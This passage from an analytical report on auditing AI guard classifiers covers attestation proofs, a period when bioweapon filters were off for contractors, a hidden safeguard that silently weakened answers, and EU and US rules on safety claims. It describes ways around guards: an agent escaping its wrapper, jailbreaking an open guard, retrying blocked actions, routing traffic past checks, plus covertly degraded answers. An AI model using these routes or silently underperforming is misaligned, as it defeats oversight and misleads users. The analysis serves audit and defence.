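| Weights | The published file of an open guard, but not the installed one | Changed verdicts on repeated test cases | Hashes of the tested and installed files |
| Policy version | Whatever the operator publishes | The same, plus any policy the customer wrote | The dated history, and the version used in training |
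| Threshold | Usually nothing | A rise or fall in refusals | The setting and the record of changes to it |
| Routing | A general description, if the operator publishes one | Notices of a refusal or a switch to another model, if the operator shows them | The configuration, and the results of test requests sent by each route |
| Traffic covered | Only what the operator reports | Nothing about other people's traffic | The number of verdicts compared with the number of exchanges, for each route |

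A customer can partly check for changes by sending the same set of test cases every week. If many verdicts change, something in the system has probably changed, but the customer can't tell whether it was the guard's threshold, policy or weights, or whether the model behind the guard has started refusing requests itself. An auditor with access to the system can tell these causes apart, but should still send some cases through the live service, because a settings file shows only the intended configuration.

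### A signed proof that the guard ran

Jin and colleagues designed proof-of-guardrail for users who have no access to the operator's systems and don't trust the operator. They worried that developers might advertise a guard and then skip it or run a weakened version. Proof-of-guardrail relies on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a computer that lets outsiders verify which program is running in it. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran on which input.

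They built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on Amazon's cloud. It works as follows:

1. The developer puts the guard and its settings into a wrapper program that controls everything going into and out of the agent. When the wrapper loads, the secure environment computes a hash of it, called the measurement, *m*.
2. The developer then loads the agent, which can stay secret because *m* doesn't cover it.
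3. A user sends a message, *x*. The wrapper runs the agent with the guard, produces a response, *r*, and computes a second hash, d = Hash(x, r).
4. The secure environment signs a document containing *m* and *d*, using a key that the developer can't obtain.
5. The user checks the signature against Amazon's published certificate, works out from the guard's public code what *m* should be, and recomputes *d* from the message and the response.

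If all three checks succeed, the published guard ran when the agent produced this response to this message. Removing a line from the guard would change *m*, and a response edited afterwards would not match *d*. The wrapper can leave *x* out of the second hash, but then the proof doesn't tie the response to a particular message.

Jin and colleagues simulated tampering by changing a line of the guard's code ten times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times, and the response 100 times. The user's checks detected every change. This shows that the implementation works as intended, but it is weaker evidence of security against a skilled attacker, who would look for flaws in the hardware or the wrapper instead of changing bytes at random. The user still has to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing key.

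The secure environment made the system about 34 percent slower on average. On the ToxicChat examples, generating and checking a response took about 3.5 seconds, including 0.1 seconds for the attestation, compared with 2.5 seconds on an ordinary server. The user's check took five milliseconds. The secure server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the ordinary server's $0.0104, mainly because the guard's whole software environment has to fit in memory. This is still a small expense for an insurer, at about $138 a month.

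Those figures don't include running the guard model on the secure server. In the experiment, the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3 through an outside service, so *m* covered the code that contacted the service but not the guard's weights. If the service had switched to a different version of Llama Guard, *m* would have stayed the same. The wrapper can verify that it has reached the genuine service, but Jin and colleagues leave the user to decide whether to trust it. Running the weights inside the secure environment would close this gap. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter guard would need about 16 gigabytes of protected memory for the weights alone.

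### Why a valid proof is not a correct verdict

The guard has to be open because the user needs its code to compute the expected measurement. With a secret guard, *m* could show that the same program ran today as yesterday, but the user wouldn't know what that program was. An auditor could examine a secret guard privately and publish its measurement for users to compare. Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on such a third party, but a company that has already hired an auditor may not mind.

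Openness also helps a dishonest developer, who can practise on a copy of the guard. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent whose developer has jailbroken the guard, so the agent can give users false advice with a valid proof attached to each response. Honest developers will also produce valid proofs of wrong verdicts, since Llama Guard 3 missed nearly half of the unsafe examples in the same experiment. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They suggest that users insist on guards that researchers have tested and recognised as best practice.

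Suppose a company runs its retention guard in this way. For the 400-day record, the attestation could prove that a particular guard received a particular description and allowed the company to keep the record, but not that the description stated the record's age correctly. A user who has the guard's weights could rerun the case and confirm the verdict, but this wouldn't show whether the verdict depended on the 90-day limit.

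Each attestation also covers only one exchange. In a demonstration on Telegram, users could request a proof in the chat. A dishonest operator could let most traffic bypass the guard, and only users who asked for a proof would notice. An auditor would therefore have to compare the number of attestations with the total number of exchanges, preferably using a count that the operator doesn't control.

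The agent may also be able to interfere with the guard, since both run inside the same secure environment. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent execute commands there, the agent could bypass the guard without changing *m*. Jin and colleagues recommend letting developers add the agent only as text, such as a prompt, not as executable code.

### Eleven months without the filters

A company can leave traffic unguarded by accident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed that classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had been off for some Anthropic contractors, who rate Claude's replies and test it for weaknesses.

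Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms the contractors used from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even a low-level malicious actor.

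Anthropic says the cause was a technical mistake. A setting meant only for internal use had been switching off the classifiers on the contractors' traffic and the logging of classifier alerts, so nobody could find the affected conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts.

The classifiers could have passed every test in the earlier sections, since nothing was wrong with their weights or constitution. Customers couldn't have found the gap either, because the classifiers still screened customers' requests. An auditor with access could have found it by sending one plainly forbidden request through each route, or by counting the classifiers' verdicts.

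At the 0.05 percent refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on customer traffic, the classifier would have refused about 66,500 of the 133 million exchanges. Contractors' conversations differ from customers', so the true number might have been far from this, but a count of zero should have made someone suspicious. An empty list of alerts could also mean that nobody broke the rules, so the operator has to record permitted cases as well as flagged ones.

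After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the model's safeguards. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* reports that people read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the deliberate tests. They found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

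This is fairly reassuring, but that depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. People read only the transcripts it flagged, so they couldn't find the ones it missed. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it hadn't found. According to Clubic, it raised its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible". Zvi agrees that the likelihood of similar mistakes is the main worry. He adds that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had bypassed them entirely, without needing a jailbreak.

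In April 2026, contractors at a data-labelling company got around the normal controls by exploiting a flaw to obtain a key to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. The access stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of hearing about it from outside the company.

A company may have good reasons for letting some people use a model with weaker safeguards, since testers sometimes need to see what the model can do without them. An auditor should ask for a list of every setting that can weaken or disable a guard, and of everyone who can use it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 31, describes new controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An insurer could easily have a similar gap if its guard checked the agent that talks to customers but not the one its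 claims staff use, even though data protection law applies to both.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5's launch raised a different problem, because Anthropic had disclosed a safeguard but designed it so that users wouldn't know when it affected them. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building training systems or designing specialised chips. Anthropic described it in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests and safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* places the passage on page 13, and Willison (2026), who quotes it, gives the document's length as 319 pages.

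In the original design, Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, or applying a small amount of extra training. The user would not be told. Two days later, after many researchers objected, Anthropic changed the safeguard and revised its *System Card* (2026) to match.

| | June 9 version | June 11 version |
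|---|---|---|
| Requests covered | Frontier model development, with three examples | The same, with the same examples |
| Effect of a flag | Fable 5 gives a less effective answer | In the apps, an Opus model answers instead; for developers using the programming interface, the default is a refusal |
| What the user learns | Nothing | Which model answered, or the reason for the refusal |
| Estimated reach | About 0.03 percent of traffic, in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations | No estimate |

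Anthropic's reason for the safeguard is that Claude could speed up other developers who build equally risky systems with weaker protections. In the revised card, the company acknowledges that it is unsure how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the company wanted to avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic had a separate reason for hiding the safeguard's effects. In a second post, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives. It then called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

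The security argument has some force, because a hidden safeguard gives attackers no refusals to learn from. But hiding the safeguard also prevents everyone else from checking it. A researcher whose harmless request triggered it would get a worse answer and would probably blame the model or the prompt. People can't complain about a decision they don't know about, so the company loses one of its usual ways of finding false positives. Fortune (2026) reports that critics expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it wouldn't.

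From the published passage, an auditor could learn that the rule existed and roughly what it covered, but the passage gave only a few examples, not the full text. Before the change, a customer couldn't test where the boundary lay, because a poor answer might have had some other cause. Now a customer can send similar requests and record which ones trigger the notice. People could test a guard that enforced fraud law in the same way if the operator told them when it flagged a request, and the operator wouldn't have to reveal the guard's score or threshold.

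The system card's changelog dates the revision and describes what changed, but the revised section no longer contains the original passage. Comparing the two versions requires an old copy or someone else's quotation, so an auditor should save every published policy on the day of the test.

### Fewer blocks under a rewritten constitution

Users also complained about Fable 5's visible safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, reports that harmless requests triggered them and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Biology queries were a particular problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, acknowledges that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all of them blocked.

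Anthropic says it started so broadly because the model could seriously help someone developing a biological weapon, and because dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. Scientists have to grow a live virus to make some vaccines, for example, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also estimates that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

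The June system card describes the scope of the biology classifiers in two ways. One passage says they trigger on "topics related to" biology and chemistry, which could include a question about a blood test. Another says they restrict "frontier research capabilities in biology", which would not include such a question. A reader who relied on the second description would not have expected the model's refusal to explain a lab result.

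In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, fell by about 85 percent. Fable 5 can now help much more often with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and can do more for doctors. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback.

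Anthropic described these changes but didn't publish either version of the constitution with the announcement, so a reader can't compare the clauses or check whether the classifier follows the new ones. Someone who knew only the safeguard's stated aim, preventing the misuse of dangerous biology, couldn't have predicted that most of the blocks would disappear, because that aim was the same in June and August.

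The 85 percent drop in fallbacks doesn't measure a gain in accuracy, because it combines a narrower rule with a classifier that may also be better at applying it. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks and the new one causes 150 on the same traffic. Anthropic calls the unnecessary blocks false positives, which is reasonable if the standard is whether a request was harmful. But Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all biology, so many of the 850 blocks that disappeared were correct under the rule at the time. The drop also doesn't show how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses, although Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

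The same difficulty affects a later update. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity, and attributes this partly to the new model now being allowed to help people find software vulnerabilities. An auditor who compares error rates across versions should label the test cases under both policies. Otherwise, a company could lower its guard's false positive rate just by permitting more requests.

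The consequences of a flag can also change. Fable 5 falls back to the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 in June and Opus 5 by August, so a different model answered blocked questions even if the classifier's verdict was the same. The consequences also depend on how someone uses the service. In the apps, another model takes over automatically, but a developer's agent receives a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. An auditor who tests only the app won't find out what happens to an agent halfway through processing an insurance claim.

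## Stating what the audit supports

No audit of a learned guard can support the claim that "this agent's guardrail stops it breaking data-protection law," which an insurer may want to make after putting its AI agent through these checks. "Stops" implies that the guard never misses a violation, and "data-protection law" covers every duty in the GDPR, including those the policy never mentions. The present tense also implies that the guard will still work after its next update. The auditor can instead support several narrower claims, each with its own evidence and conditions for lapsing.

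### Narrower claims

Suppose version 3.2 of the insurer's guard screens what the agent does with customers' files, under a policy that contains the 90-day retention rule. The findings might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Subject | What the auditor can state | Evidence | When the statement lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | "The policy of October 1, 2026 implements the GDPR's storage limit for customer records. It doesn't cover consent, access requests or transfers abroad." | Both texts and a lawyer's clause-by-clause comparison | The law or official guidance changes, or the insurer edits the policy or uses the data for a new purpose |
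| Rule test | "Version 3.2 got all four verdicts right in 54 of 60 crossed sets built from this policy." | The sets of opposed rules and paired cases, the exact prompt, the reasoning setting and the verdicts | Retraining, or a new prompt, threshold or reasoning setting |
| Error rates | "At a threshold of 0.5, version 3.2 flagged 270 of 300 violations that lawyers wrote, and 3 of 6,000 permitted actions sampled from October's traffic." | The labelled cases, the labelling instructions and a list of earlier test runs | Retraining, a new threshold, a new model behind the agent, or new kinds of customer |
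| Evasion | "Four testers spent 80 hours attacking the live service, without the weights. They found two bypasses, which the insurer has fixed." | The testers' logs and tools, the agreed definition of a bypass, and a retest | A fixed expiry date, or earlier after retraining, a new threshold, a newly published attack or new tools for the agent |
| Coverage | "In November the guard gave verdicts on 998,700 of the agent's 1,000,000 actions. The other 1,300 went through a bulk-export tool." | File hashes, the routing settings, test requests by each route and an independent count of actions | Any new route or tool, or any new setting that can switch the guard off |

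Each count needs a margin of error. If the test cases are a fair sample of their kind, 270 out of 300 is compatible with a true recall of 86 to 93 percent, and 54 out of 60 with a success rate of 80 to 95 percent. Three wrongful flags in 6,000 are compatible with a true rate of about 100 to 1,500 per million permitted actions, so reporting only "0.05 percent" greatly overstates the precision.

A press office can easily make this wording misleading. "Flagged 270 of 300 violations that lawyers wrote" becomes "catches 90 percent of violations", which is a claim about real violations, and nobody has a list of those. Changing "flagged" to "stopped" is misleading if a flag only queues the case for later review, because the agent may already have acted. "Accurate" is probably the worst word to use, because if 100 actions in a million break the rule, a guard that never flags anything is 99.99 percent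 accurate.

Kolt and colleagues say that designers must decide, among other things, the level of assurance, and they contrast probabilistic specifications with formal guarantees. A learned guard supports only probabilistic claims. If the insurer also runs a coded rule, the auditor can say "always" about that rule, as long as the auditor also names the inputs that the rule uses without verifying them.

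If the insurer retrains the guard, the rule test, error rates and evasion result no longer apply, but the comparison between policy and law still does. If the insurer changes only the threshold, an auditor who kept the guard's raw scores can recount the errors at the new setting without labelling more cases, unless the insurer used those same cases to choose it. The audit contract should require the insurer to report such changes, because it will know about them long before the auditor does.

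Even together, these statements don't support the sentence the insurer wanted. The guard missed 30 of the lawyers' 300 violations, and 1,300 actions never reached it. The retention policy also doesn't cover a customer's right under the GDPR to a copy of her file.

### What European law asks a company to show

The GDPR applies to the insurer directly. A company that decides how to use personal data must be able to show that it complies, and must review its technical measures and update them where necessary. It must also regularly test its data security measures. The regulation doesn't mention classifiers or set an error rate, so a data protection authority would have to judge whether the insurer's evidence was good enough.

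The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on online platforms and other intermediaries, is more specific. Article 15 requires all but small providers to report on their content moderation at least once a year. The report must give the precise purposes of any automated tools, "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", and any safeguards. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. This is close to the error-rate statement in the table, but Article 15 doesn't define accuracy. A platform might count as errors only the removals it reversed on appeal, which would leave out every violation the classifier missed and every wrongful removal that nobody appealed.

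Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes someone's post must give reasons, including the facts it relied on, the legal or contractual ground, and whether it used automated means. A platform using a classifier that doesn't consult the rules could probably meet this requirement formally by citing whichever clause best fits the post.

The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 37, the auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who couldn't examine some element has to explain why, which is good practice for any audit of a guard. If the insurer refused to hand over its training examples, the report should mention the refusal, because readers will otherwise assume the auditor examined them.

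For the insurer, however, the DSA is only an analogy, because it defines content moderation as dealing with material that users of a service provide. This definition covers a marketplace's classifier for listings, even if sellers' AI agents write the listings, but not a guard that monitors a company's own agent working on the company's files.

The EU AI Act may apply to the insurer's guard, depending on what the agent does. If the agent helps set prices for individual life or health insurance, the Act classes it as high-risk. The provider must then test the system against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds, declare its accuracy in the instructions for use, and make it resilient to outside manipulation. These duties cover the whole system, so the provider's tests would include a guard built into it. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check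 that a system meets the Act's requirements, so the Act also has a lapse condition. An agent that only files and deletes old records would probably not be high-risk. The duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses like insurance pricing, until December 2027 at the latest.

Other parts of the Act require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. It lists filters on inputs and outputs among the possible safeguards and calls for safeguards to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. Developers who sign it must explain why they consider the remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The last column of the table serves the same purpose for the insurer.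 But the code binds the developer of the model, not an insurer that builds an agent on it. The risks every signatory must assess are also different: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

### State laws on frontier developers

California already regulates what some developers may say about their safeguards. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model or about how the developer manages that risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers must also publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess whether their mitigations work. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

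In California, "catastrophic" means roughly death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This law probably covers Anthropic's statements about its classifiers for biological weapons, but it does not cover an insurer's statements about its retention guard.

### Auditors by the end of the year

At the federal level, the main commitment to auditing is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agreement between President Trump and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies added deadlines on December 3, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's statement that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each "form an internal team and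 hire an external auditor" by December 31. They have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place.

The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. No deadline requires them to finish, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's description of the auditor's task, which is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is a useful test of coverage, and it might well have exposed the setting that left Anthropic's contractors without bioweapon filters for eleven months, since nobody had intended that. It is a much weaker test of a policy or of a guard's use of it, because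 the company decides what it intends. For example, a rule-blind guard is operating as intended if the company intends only to flag records that look overdue.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single way of testing, though the companies will meet to develop standards. Two auditors could therefore reach the same conclusion, in the same words, after very different tests. The accord covers AI agents, since the companies promise to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, but it doesn't name data protection. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the four commitments don't cover what the company may then tell the public.

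### Deceptive claims about a guard

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading claims about a guard, whatever the guard's purpose, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. In comments to the agency, the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, notes that deception ordinarily requires a material representation, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. Suppose an online shop's privacy policy promises that its AI agent never keeps customers' data for more than 90 days. Customers could reasonably rely on that promise, and a single record kept for 400 days would make it false.

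The FTC has already applied this law to a learned classifier. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the company had built the model behind the tool for academic writing, and that the tool was only 53 percent accurate on general text in independent tests. Under the settlement, Workado needs reliable evidence for any such claim. A vendor makes much the same mistake when it quotes its guard's recall without naming the test cases.

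Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts that earlier focus on exaggerated capabilities with a proposal the FTC issued in July 2026. The agency would use Section 5 against companies that steer outputs toward undisclosed objectives instead of what users request or reasonably expect, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains. Companies could protect themselves by disclosing the objective clearly, conspicuously and repeatedly, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). The safeguard that secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers would have been hard to judge under this proposal, because Anthropic had disclosed it, but deep inside a very long document. The International Center for Law & Economics doubts that the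 agency has a viable legal basis for enforcing the proposal. The proposal also covers what a model produces, not how well a safeguard works, so it wouldn't settle whether the insurer's sentence is acceptable.

The FTC's current investigation may be more relevant. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency is investigating possible consumer protection violations at the two companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency has asked for marketing materials and documents on incidents and safeguards. The agency could then compare what the companies said about their safeguards with what happened, though it hasn't announced any findings. For now, the general ban on deception applies to claims about guards, but neither the accord nor the July proposal sets out what evidence such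 a claim needs.

### Proof before deployment

O'Keefe and colleagues would require evidence earlier, before an agent starts work. In some high-stakes settings, especially government, they want the law to permit deployment only if the agent achieves some minimum score on a technical evaluation. So they would accept statistical proof, and they are even open to letting an agent sometimes take an action that may turn out to be illegal. They leave open what the minimum score should be, which laws the evaluation should cover, and how strictly an agent must follow each one.

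They are less certain about private companies and mention lighter requirements. Developers could be required to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents follow them in evaluations. Agents could also carry digital IDs showing that they achieved a minimum score on a law-following benchmark, and the government's own agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks one.

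A single minimum score would be a poor standard. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 cases, ten of which concern constitutional rights. An agent that gets those ten wrong and everything else right scores 99 percent. Separate minimums for the most important laws would keep that agent from passing. The workshop proceedings from Lawfare list further questions to ask about any benchmark: whether its cases resemble real use, how subjective the correct answers are, whether they stay correct over time, whether the cases could leak into training data, and whether developers can game it. Leaks would be particularly damaging to the ID scheme, because an ID might then certify only that the agent had been trained on the test cases.

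Whether a guard classifier could supply the proof depends on whether the evaluation is meant to test the model on its own or as part of a larger system, a distinction made in the Lawfare proceedings. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly want the agent itself to be law-following, with a strong motivation to obey the law among its "basic drives". A guard provides no evidence of that, because an AI henchman would still be a henchman with a good guard around it.

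A guard can help the whole system pass, however. Suppose an agent attempts something unlawful in 5 percent of test cases, and the guard blocks 90 percent of attempts. The system then breaks the law in

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 percent

of cases, which would satisfy a limit of 1 percent that the agent alone would fail. But this assumes that the agent gives up after one refusal. If it tries five different ways, each with an independent 10 percent chance of getting through, the figure becomes

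0.05 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 2 percent

and the system fails. The evaluation therefore has to let the agent keep trying, and a guard's recall on single cases can't replace it.

A guard also covers less than O'Keefe and colleagues propose. They want agents to follow the law in general rather than a fixed list of commands, but a guard checks at most what its policy covers. The insurer's retention guard, for example, provides no evidence about whether the agent would commit fraud.

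Control of the guard is a bigger problem in government, where the official who gives an unlawful order may also be able to raise the threshold or route the agent's actions around the guard. A refusal trained into the agent itself is harder for an official to switch off, though someone with the agent's weights might be able to train it away. The guard would be better evidence if an independent body, such as an inspector general, controlled its settings and received an attestation for every action.

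The guard may be more useful for measuring the agent's conduct. An agency could run the agent in a limited trial, with the guard flagging every apparent attempt to break a rule and people checking the flags. If they confirmed 45 attempts and the guard's recall was 90 percent, the agent probably made about 50. This is evidence about the agent's conduct at work, which may differ from its conduct in an evaluation. The estimate would be too low if the agent's attempts were harder to detect than the violations used to measure recall, so reviewers would also need to read a random sample of the actions the guard did not flag.
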